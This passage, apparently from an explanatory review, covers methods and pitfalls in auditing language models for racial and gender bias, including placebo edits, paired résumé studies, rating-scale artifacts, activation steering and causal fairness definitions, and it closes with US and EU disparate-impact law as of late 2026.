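An auditor can also make a similar edit that has nothing to do with the attribute. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added words such as "White" and "Black" to questions from existing fairness tests, turning "a man and a woman" into "a Black man and a Black woman". The correct answers stayed the same. As a placebo, they put the word "standing" in the same position.

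They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. These are the changes after each word was added.

| Model | "White" | "Black" | "Standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
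| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

For three of the models, the effect of "Black" is far too large to be explained by adding an extra word. The effect of "White" is less certain, because "standing" moved GPT-5-mini's score by more, in the opposite direction. The larger Qwen model responded most to the placebo, but both Qwen models hardly responded to any of the words, so an average over all five models hides how much these two differ from the other three.

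One placebo word is a weak control, because "standing" may have unusual effects. The F1 score also doesn't show which group a model favors. The models gave more correct answers after the word "Black" appeared, which could mean that the word made them less likely to rely on stereotypes.

Placebos can also expose a misleading finding of fairness. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When a model saw two such applications side by side, it declared a tie. The models also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, apparently because they detected that the rest of the content was the same. They nearly always identified an undisguised audit as an audit. These ties are therefore weak evidence that a model would treat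 the two races equally when choosing between real applicants, whose files are never identical.

### One application at a time, or two side by side

The same edit can also give different results depending on how the auditor presents the applications. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested this with appeals for charitable aid. The models favored ethnic minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side.

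Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal also occurs in other fields. In hiring, lending and triage, minority applicants again had an advantage when models rated them individually, at about half the size reported for charitable aid. In side-by-side decisions, any penalty in hiring was smaller than the published one, but the lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large. Being listed first gave applicants an advantage as large as any demographic effect in the study. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first would mistake this advantage for a racial preference, so each pair has to appear in both orders.

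### When errors lean in one direction

Averaging signed changes removes the effects of wording only if they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they aren't. It studies language models used to judge bias in other texts. In one item, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A chatbot may name one of the two or decline to choose, and the judge has to classify its response accordingly.

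Ryu and colleagues took 3,822 such responses, added typos to about 30% of the words and ran the judges again. They counted how often a verdict changed from neutral to biased (the judge now thought the response favored one person) and how often the reverse happened.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
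| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had originally labeled about 2,100 of the responses neutral, so typos changed roughly 11% of its neutral verdicts, compared with about 0.1% of the others. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict depends on the whole response, while a fragment the typos left readable can be enough to make a response seem to favor someone. The imbalance nearly disappeared with GPT-5.4, so it is mainly a problem for auditors who use small, cheap judges.

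Suppose an auditor uses Llama to compare bias in posts from two online communities, one of which types more carelessly. That community would appear more biased even if the posts had the same content. An edit test of the same posts would avoid this if both versions of each post contained the same typos.

The study tested verdicts about texts rather than scores for people, so it doesn't show that typos produce bias against applicants. Ryu and colleagues also didn't check whether the new verdicts followed stereotypes. The people in each item differ only by name, so a judge may instead have matched a misspelled name to the wrong person.

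### The ends of the scale

A consistent penalty can appear to change from one résumé to another because rating scales have a minimum and a maximum. In an invented example, a model rates applicants from 1 to 5. Before fitting the score to that scale, it subtracts 0.8 points for a woman's name and adds 1 point for a certificate, whoever the applicant is.

| | Man's name | Woman's name | Difference |
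|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying score without certificate | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Underlying score with certificate | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Reported score without certificate | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Reported score with certificate | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The scale stops at 5, so the man with a certificate could not score any higher. This limit accounts for the entire 0.4-point difference between the two reported gaps. An auditor who subtracts one gap from the other, a comparison called difference-in-differences, would wrongly conclude that a certificate halves the bias against women.

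Rounding also distorts the measured penalty. If the model can report only whole numbers, scores of 4.4 and 3.6 both become 4, and the penalty of 0.8 disappears. Scores of 4.6 and 4.4 become 5 and 4, so a penalty of 0.2 becomes a full point. These errors mostly average out over many varied résumés, but the effect of the ceiling doesn't, because it is always in the same direction.

A ceiling on scores can make random instability look like a penalty. Suppose the maximum score is 5, a résumé scores 4.9, and any edit moves the underlying score up or down by 0.5 with equal probability. The edited résumés get either 4.4 or 5, and average 4.7. If the auditor compares a résumé that has no name with the same résumé with a woman's name, the name seems to lower the score by 0.2 points on average. Adding a man's name would have the same effect, so comparing two résumés that both have a name avoids the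 problem.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested the effect of limits and rounding on simulated data in which attributes never interacted. After the scores were rounded to fit the answer scales, a test for interactions gave positive results significantly more often than the expected 5% in 19 of 20 settings. The paper treats these as real interactions on the answer scale, which is reasonable because an applicant's outcome depends on the reported score. But such an interaction doesn't show that the model itself weighs the name differently when there is a certificate.

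A real example comes from *CoMPASS* (2026), which measures whether chatbots encourage people to become emotionally attached to them. Two language models judged the same responses, and the study compared scores in a treatment condition with scores in a control condition. One judge often gave zeros, and its average score for the control responses was 0.29. The other almost never gave a zero, so its scale effectively started higher, and its control average was 1.21. Of the 24 differences between treatment and control, one was negative with the first judge and eight were negative with the second. An auditor who compares demographic groups using a judge like the second could also get the direction of an effect wrong.

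Changing only the rating scale can also change scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), doing so shifted toxicity judgments by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. This shift cancels out in an edit test if both versions are rated on the same scale, but it makes cue effects hard to compare between audits that use different scales.

Auditors can check for these artifacts in two ways:

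- They can see whether the changes depend on how close the original score was to the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this for judges who had seen an earlier score. For every point of distance from the top of the scale, the drop in the rating was about 0.2 points smaller, as a ceiling would predict. The estimate became too imprecise to be significant once the analysis allowed for differences between models and types of task.
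- They can express the result on more than one scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), which studies accuracy and not bias, calculated a difference-in-differences in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. It was positive on all three, but the share of a benchmark gain that failed to carry over to real data ranged from 60% to 80%. If a racial difference is positive in points and negative in log-odds, its direction depends on the choice of scale.

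### When the model changes

Even a carefully controlled cue effect applies only to the version of the model tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers act as venture investors and decide how much to invest in startups that differed only in their founders' gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated the audit three times over 13 months. A model with the same name in the provider's system showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. When providers replaced a model, the bias persisted in the successor, but its size and form changed.

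Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before they changed or retired a model. Facchini recommends that organizations record which version produced each response and repeat the audit when the model changes. They also have to repeat the paraphrase or placebo baseline, because a new version may be more or less sensitive to wording.

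## Where do controlled tests still find direct bias?

In the hospital example, direct bias accounted for one of the six points in the raw gap, and differences in experience and the batches accounted for the other five. A raw gap can therefore overstate direct bias even when some exists. Researchers can use edit tests to look for direct bias in real models, because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. Several large tests from 2025 and 2026 found differences between groups, and most of the recent differences found in hiring favor Black applicants and women.

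### Thousands of paired résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models a real entry-level job posting and one applicant's profile, and asked whether to invite the applicant to a phone screen. The two profiles in each of the 24,024 pairs had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. These are the results for five of the models. A positive gap means the model favored white names.

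| Model | Released | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.6 |

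GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models to favor white names. Nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. The other four showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, ten models favored women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference.

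These gaps are small, but economists take some small gaps in human hiring seriously. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies that found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white names. They describe their own results as a reversal between generations of models, but a single model released in 2023 is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The tests didn't include a placebo, such as replacing one white name with another. Much of the random movement canceled out in the averages. GPT-oss-120b, for example, changed its answer in almost 12% of pairs but favored neither race. However, the confidence intervals come from resampling the job postings, not the names, so they don't fully account for quirks of the names on the two lists. Repeatedly splitting the white names into two random groups and comparing them would show how large a gap can arise without any difference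 in race, which matters most for interpreting the smallest gaps.

### Adding details about the employer

Gao and colleagues told the models little about each employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether details about the employer matter. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and sex, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

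With a simple prompt, four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then named the employer as Meta and added the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. All four models then favored Black applicants, Mistral by 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored them by 6 to 9 points. The models also favored women over men, though generally by smaller margins.

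The gaps were about as large when Meta's description omitted its passages about diversity. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Reading the reasons would not have revealed the bias, because none mentioned race or sex, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when those signals changed. For example, Claude accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker, and both explanations raised the same concern about a career spent in the military and government.

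The simple test may also have found little bias because Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in it, compared with 40% in the realistic test. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a preference can change few decisions. If Mistral's preference had been equally strong in both tests, measured in log-odds, the 11-point gap in the realistic test would correspond to a gap of roughly five points in the simple one, but the simple test found a gap of about two. The employer's details therefore seem to have strengthened the preference as well as making it easier to detect.

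Karvonen and Marks didn't compare these gaps with the gap from swapping two names of the same race, so some of each gap could come from the particular names. But they found a similar preference when they removed the names and instead listed membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or academic focus.

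### Neutralizing race inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. They took a separate set of artificial scenarios, separately averaged the activations for those about Black people and those about white people, and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the activations for the two groups differ.

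Write v for the activations at some point in an applicant's text, v·u for their position along that direction, and b for the midpoint between the two groups. The edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Because u has length 1, the edited activations are at position b whichever race the name signals. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for sex, at every layer and every word.

In the four open models, the gaps fell to less than one point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. The edit also reduced the gaps caused by college affiliations. Because the direction came from scenarios unrelated to those résumés, these reductions make it less likely that an accident of wording was the main cause. Neutralizing an unrelated direction in the same way would have been a good placebo test, since any large edit might disturb a preference.

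The results show some sign of such a disturbance. With the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67% after it, a rise of 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one adds only six points to the overall rate, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

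### Names and dialect in text annotation

Researchers and companies also use language models to label texts, for instance as angry or professional. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations on this task.

In one experiment, Törnberg put different first names into 211 short introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." He used 40 names for each of five ethnic groups and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. The other experiment used 35 texts, each written in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English with the same content. The table shows how much the share of yes answers changed, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

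| Question | Black name instead of white name | Dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Is the person an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The two cues gave opposite results for hireability in all 19 models. An auditor who tested only names would report a small advantage for Black applicants.

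The name effects are mostly too small to establish for any single model. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 were significant after correction. The clearest effect was an advantage for Arab names on hireability, which averaged 7.6 points and was significant in 12 models. The direction also depended on the question, as models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident. Törnberg relies heavily on how many models show effects in the same direction, but the 19 models aren't independent tests, because they were given the same names and texts and were probably trained on similar data.

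Törnberg suggests that the results for names and dialect differ because developers correct the biases that are easiest to check. Anyone can compare a model's ratings of the same text under the names "Lakisha" and "Emily", so training may have removed the penalty for Black names in hiring and even reversed it. A penalty for dialect is harder to notice. The results fit this explanation, but testing it would require comparing models before and after that training.

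The dialect edit also changes much more of the text than the name edit does. Two of the questions in the table are about the language itself, so a model that rates the dialect as unprofessional is at least answering the question Törnberg asked, however unfair its standard. Answers to questions unrelated to grammar are better evidence of a stereotype. Llama 4 Maverick never answered yes to the prison question when the introduction was in standard English, but did so 22% of the time when it was in dialect. For drug use, the share of yes answers rose from 0.4% to 27%.

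The answer format may have enlarged the differences. Models had to answer yes if a statement was more likely than not to be true. If a model's estimate falls from 55% to 45%, its answer changes from yes to no, so a 77-point gap in yes answers doesn't mean the estimate moved by 77 points.

Neither experiment had a placebo edit. For names, swapping in another name from the same group would have shown how much of a three-point gap any change of name could produce. For dialect, Törnberg could have used informal or misspelled standard English, much as Bui and colleagues did with German. People who write in the dialect get lower ratings whatever the cause, but without that control an auditor can't attribute the full 30-point gap in hireability to race.

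### Rating one applicant or choosing between two

The size of a measured bias also depends on whether the model can give two applicants the same result. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section on community activities and interests. Different versions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models judged them in three ways:

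- When a model scored one résumé at a time out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points.
- When it had to choose between two résumés, the selection rate for minority applicants was 0.39 times the rate for Anglo applicants. If every comparison has one winner, that is about 28% against 72%.
- When it could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

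Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to the forced choice. The ratio is certainly a poor measure of the size of a preference, but a small, real preference could also produce it. Suppose a model would score an Anglo applicant 80.1 and an otherwise identical Vietnamese applicant 80.0. If forced to choose, it could pick the Anglo applicant every time. That tenth of a point wouldn't matter to an employer who interviews everyone above 70, but it would matter a great deal to one who asks the model to pick one of the two.

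This study did have a placebo, a version of the section with no ethnic cues. When models chose between a résumé with this neutral section and the same résumé without the section, they picked the one with it 64.8% of the time. When the section signaled one of the five backgrounds, including Anglo, they picked the résumé with it 58.8% to 63.4% of the time. Most of the preference was therefore for the extra section itself.

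*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tested 20 models by having them choose between a man and a woman. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and stated sexes swapped. When the outcome was desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. On balance, the swap worked in the woman's favor in about one pair in eight. Being listed first had a similar effect, with the first candidate chosen 57.2% of the time. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models came closer to parity when they assessed résumés individually.

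Rozado used no placebo edit, but the experiment also asked the models to choose people for undesirable outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, and they chose women 48.7% of the time. This helps to rule out a general tendency to answer with a woman's name, which would have made them choose women more often than men for these outcomes too.

Asking a model to choose between applicants doesn't always reveal more bias than asking it to rate them separately. When models saw charity appeals side by side that differed only in the names, they mostly divided the money equally. *FairFund-Bench* reports an average racial difference of $36 out of $10,000 in these tests, compared with $121 when the appeals also differed in content.

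Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their side-by-side comparisons for the same reason and found little bias in hiring, lending or medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In individual ratings on a five-point scale, Black names gained 0.047 points in hiring, 0.045 in lending and 0.003 in triage.

To test their method, they ran a placebo comparison between applicants whose names signaled the same race and sex. They also added known penalties to the triage rankings to see whether the method would detect them. It estimated a half-place penalty as 0.48 places and a quarter-place penalty as 0.19, but couldn't reliably distinguish penalties of a tenth of a place or less from zero. With extra data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names.

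Vohra and Ravikiran also found confounding in one of their own edit tests. When they reworded the instructions for a sample of job applications, applications with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points. But the schedule for assigning names had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

### Internal differences and equal decisions

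Some researchers look for bias in a model's activations when its decisions show none. A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something in the text, such as an applicant's race or expertise. It mediates a name's effect on a decision if changing the name changes the representation, and that change alters the decision.

In a linear model, the effect through the representation is the change in perceived expertise multiplied by the points per unit of expertise, just as it was for experience. If a name shifts perceived expertise by 0.2 units and each unit adds three points, the score changes by 0.6 points. Unlike years of experience, perceived expertise is inside the model, so an auditor's measurement of a name's direct effect already includes this effect.

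Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested both links in three small open models. They averaged the activations for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. They then moved the activations along the resulting direction during a hiring task to test whether it affects decisions. Gemma-2-2B normally accepted 50% of applicants. Moving its activations toward expertise raised this to 75%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 25%.

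The evidence that race or sex changes the representation is less clear. Fuentes and Mueller write that both do, but in the caption of their main chart they report no significant differences by either. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups. One model, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of applicants, so its rates couldn't differ much between groups. Its expertise scores were also often higher for the applicants it rejected, so the direction may not represent competence in that model.

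Their main experiments had no placebo edit. In one, users mention their race, sex or income when asking a work question. Having users mention an irrelevant fact instead, such as being left-handed, would show whether any personal detail changes the expertise score as much as these do.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It made different decisions in only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The results are still consistent with a gap of about half a percentage point in either direction, and Gao and colleagues needed 24,024 pairs to detect gaps that small.

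The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost zero in the model's first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. But the activations themselves also grew, and the difference was about 1% of their size both where it began to grow and where it peaked.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the analysis with pairs of names from the same racial group and found much smaller internal differences. But if both names come at random from the same list, most differences between them cancel in the average. Comparing two fixed sets of white names would be a harder test.

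Changing the activations along the racial difference altered some mortgage decisions, while changing them along same-race differences had much less effect. The racial difference can therefore influence decisions. But the changes to the activations were many times larger than the difference a name normally produces, so they don't show that it influences decisions in ordinary use.

An internal difference can leave decisions equal. Later layers may not use it, another effect of the name may cancel it, or it may be too small to move an application across the cutoff. Some internal difference is unavoidable, since a model that represented every name identically couldn't report who had applied.

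The internal difference in the mortgage test is a risk rather than a disparity, because it did applicants no measurable harm but might affect decisions under a different prompt. The open models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed almost no bias until the prompt described the employer. They also checked whether internal signals in the simple test predicted which models would later show bias. They found a suggestive correlation but drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many possible ways to analyze them. A bank that finds an internal difference like this can repeat the edit test with the prompts it plans to use.

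## When is an indirect effect also a fault?

Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed an audit for direct bias. A manager could apply it without knowing anyone's race, so the direct effect of race is zero if education is counted as a mediator. The requirement still kept most of the company's Black employees from promotion. Anyone who splits a raw gap into direct and indirect effects has to account for cases like this, because an employer could label a harm "indirect" and then ignore it.

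The split shows which route a disadvantage takes. People disagree about which routes are acceptable.

### Which routes count

On the narrowest view, only direct effects are discrimination, because an employer is responsible for how it treats applicants but didn't cause the differences between them. This view is hard to apply to a language model, because an auditor could clear any model of discrimination by counting its whole input as a mediator.

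A broader view of bias also counts effects through proxies. Binkyte and colleagues discuss a hiring system in which candidates' political beliefs influence both where they live and how much community service they do. An employer can defend a preference for community service as relevant to the job, but usually can't defend a preference for certain addresses. Binkyte and colleagues call community service an explaining variable and the address a proxy. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish qualifications from proxies in their résumé study.

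Some routes contain both a proxy for the protected attribute and an explaining variable. For example, an address can determine which school a child attends, and the school can affect the child's later qualifications. Binkyte and colleagues consider a route justifiable if it includes at least one explaining variable, so this one would count as justifiable even though it starts with an address.

On the broadest view, an effect that passes through a real qualification can also be a fault if the qualification reflects past injustice, such as segregated schooling, or if the model gives it more weight than it deserves.

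Objecting to past injustice raises the question of who should put it right. Tang and colleagues distinguish corrective justice, in which a wrongdoer makes up for harm to a victim, from distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods such as jobs. A hospital that had no part in segregating schools owes applicants nothing under corrective justice, but it may still have reason to distribute its jobs differently. Excess weight doesn't raise this question, because the hospital chose the model that applies it.

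### Unresolved discrimination and proxy discrimination

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, express these views as conditions on a causal graph. They call a variable *resolving* if we accept the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A score shows **unresolved discrimination** if some path of arrows leads from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

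"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" calls a variable a *proxy* if the attribute influences it and we have decided that it shouldn't affect the score. A score shows **potential proxy discrimination** if a path of arrows from the attribute to the score in the causal graph passes through a proxy.

The definitions treat unclassified variables differently. Suppose a résumé lists a hobby that is more common among men, and the auditor hasn't decided whether the hobby is acceptable grounds for a higher score. The path from gender through the hobby to the score counts as unresolved discrimination but not as proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues call the first viewpoint skeptic and the second benevolent.

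The word "potential" is there because effects along several paths can cancel. To find out whether they do, we set the proxy to different values and compare the scores. Write V for the proxy and do(V = v) for an intervention that sets it to v. There is no proxy discrimination if

P(Y | do(V = v)) = P(Y | do(V = v′))

for every pair of values v and v′. In other words, the scores have the same distribution whichever value we choose.

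An edit test on names comes close to checking this condition, but the condition also covers the proxy's influence on the rest of the résumé. If earlier employers rejected people for having typically Black names, some of those people have shorter work histories as a result. An edit test doesn't change the work history, so it misses that part of the effect.

Hiding a proxy from the model may not remove its influence on the score. Suppose that living in a richer neighborhood adds two years of experience because more employers are nearby, and that the model gives 1.5 points per year of experience. Moving an applicant there would raise the score by three points even if the model never saw the address. In the linear case that Kilbertus and colleagues work through, the remedy is to let the model use the proxy to cancel the proxy's influence. Here the model would have to see the address and subtract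 three points from the scores of applicants in the richer neighborhood.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistical relationships alone can't generally reveal unresolved discrimination, even after the resolving variables have been chosen, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. Other writers define "proxy discrimination" differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on correlation, causal effects and intention, and concludes that none is clearly right.

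### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter condition that needs no list of acceptable variables. A score is counterfactually fair if the same person would have had the same chance of each score as a member of another group. For a woman with observed characteristics w, this means

P(Y(x₁) = y | X = x₀, W = w) = P(Y(x₀) = y | X = x₀, W = w)

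for every score y. Everything that her sex influenced may change along with it, including her qualifications. The accountant who scored 72 and would have scored 79 as a man fails the test, whichever paths the seven points took.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group.

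Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is G + U, where U is aggressiveness and G is 1 for members of a racial group and 0 for others. An insurer that bases the price on this preference charges members of the group one unit too much. If it subtracts G, the price depends only on aggressiveness. Race then has an indirect effect of +1 through the choice of car, a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of zero. The insurer has achieved counterfactual fairness by using race in the price, which someone who objects only to direct effects would call discrimination.

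The two approaches also disagree about Berkeley. In Bickel and colleagues' invented example, the department of machismatics admits half of its applicants and the department of social warfare admits a third, regardless of sex. If we accept department choice as a resolving variable, there is no unresolved discrimination.

Counterfactual fairness depends on which department each woman would have chosen had she been a man. Suppose the women would then have chosen departments in the same proportions as the actual men, and none would have switched away from machismatics. About 61% of the women who applied to social warfare would have applied to machismatics instead, and this group's average chance of admission would have been about 43% rather than 33%. The process isn't counterfactually fair, even though neither department considers sex.

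That calculation depends on assumptions about individual women that nobody can check, which is partly why Kilbertus and colleagues avoid committing to individual effects. Kusner and colleagues allow versions of their condition that exempt certain paths, and exempting the choice of department would remove the disagreement.

The stricter condition is most appealing where qualifications reflect earlier discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender predicting which clients will default. Some employers are prejudiced, so members of one group are more often unemployed than equally qualified people, and they default more often as a result. Even a perfect prediction of default would be counterfactually unfair. But a lender that ignores the difference may make more loans that clients can't repay, which could hurt the people it means to help. In a test on law school data, the counterfactually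 fair models also predicted students' first-year grades less accurately than a model that used race and sex.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to giving every group the same distribution of predictions, which would make the raw gap zero. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The two conditions can certainly differ when there is a confounder. Sex doesn't cause age, so a model that scores applicants by age alone is counterfactually fair. It will still produce a raw gap if the male applicants are older.

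### Legal tests for indirect effects

American employment law has its own procedure for separating acceptable indirect effects from unacceptable ones. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, summarizes the traditional steps:

1. The worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, a defense called business necessity.
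3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude more women than men, and it is legal only if business necessity justifies it. A construction company might be able to show this, but an accounting firm presumably couldn't, so the disparity is grounds for a claim but doesn't settle whether the requirement is legal. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), applies the same standard to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she asks whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

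The European Union's test has a similar structure. Under its Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage. The employer can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The claimant doesn't always need statistics either, since it can be enough that the practice is liable to cause the disadvantage.

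Neither test requires the claimant to prove a direct effect. A model that ignored every identity cue could still break the law if it gave candidates a large advantage for something that is irrelevant to the job and more common among men than women.

### American enforcement in late 2026

By December 2026, federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing the American rules on disparate impact, although Congress hadn't repealed them. President Trump told agencies to deprioritize such cases in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the EEOC decided that September to close nearly all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. The workers who filed them could still sue on their own. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists,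 whose work is critical to cases about AI in hiring.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It objected that employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. Under its proposed reading, courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar practices are job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. The worker would also have to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity, and a raw gap would rarely be enough to show this.

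The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still bring private lawsuits, and state laws still apply. But the federal retreat has continued:

- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
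- In late October, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a case about statistical evidence. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that a Maryland school district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools when selecting students for special programs. The share of Asian American students fell, and a group of parents sued. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students weren't underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

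The justices will consider whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove that the district discriminated intentionally. A raw gap in a group's favor can't show that the policy did the group no harm, because a group can lose places and still do better than average. Applying the old and new policies to the same applicants would show how many places the group lost because of the change. The ruling could also affect employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

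### How much weight does an input deserve?

An auditor needs to know how well a qualification predicts good work to judge business necessity or whether a model overweights that qualification. In the hospital example, the model gave γ = 1.5 points for each year of experience, and the men had two fewer years than the women (β = −2). The indirect effect was γβ, or −3 points.

Now suppose a year of experience improves a nurse's work by an amount that deserves only γ\* = 0.5 points. We can then split the indirect effect again:

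γβ = γ\*β + (γ − γ\*)β = −1 − 2

Differences in the quality of the nurses' work justify one of the three points the men lose, and the other two come from the model overweighting experience. If a year of experience deserved two points instead, the model would be underweighting it, and the men would lose four points under more accurate scoring, but the causal effect would still be −3.

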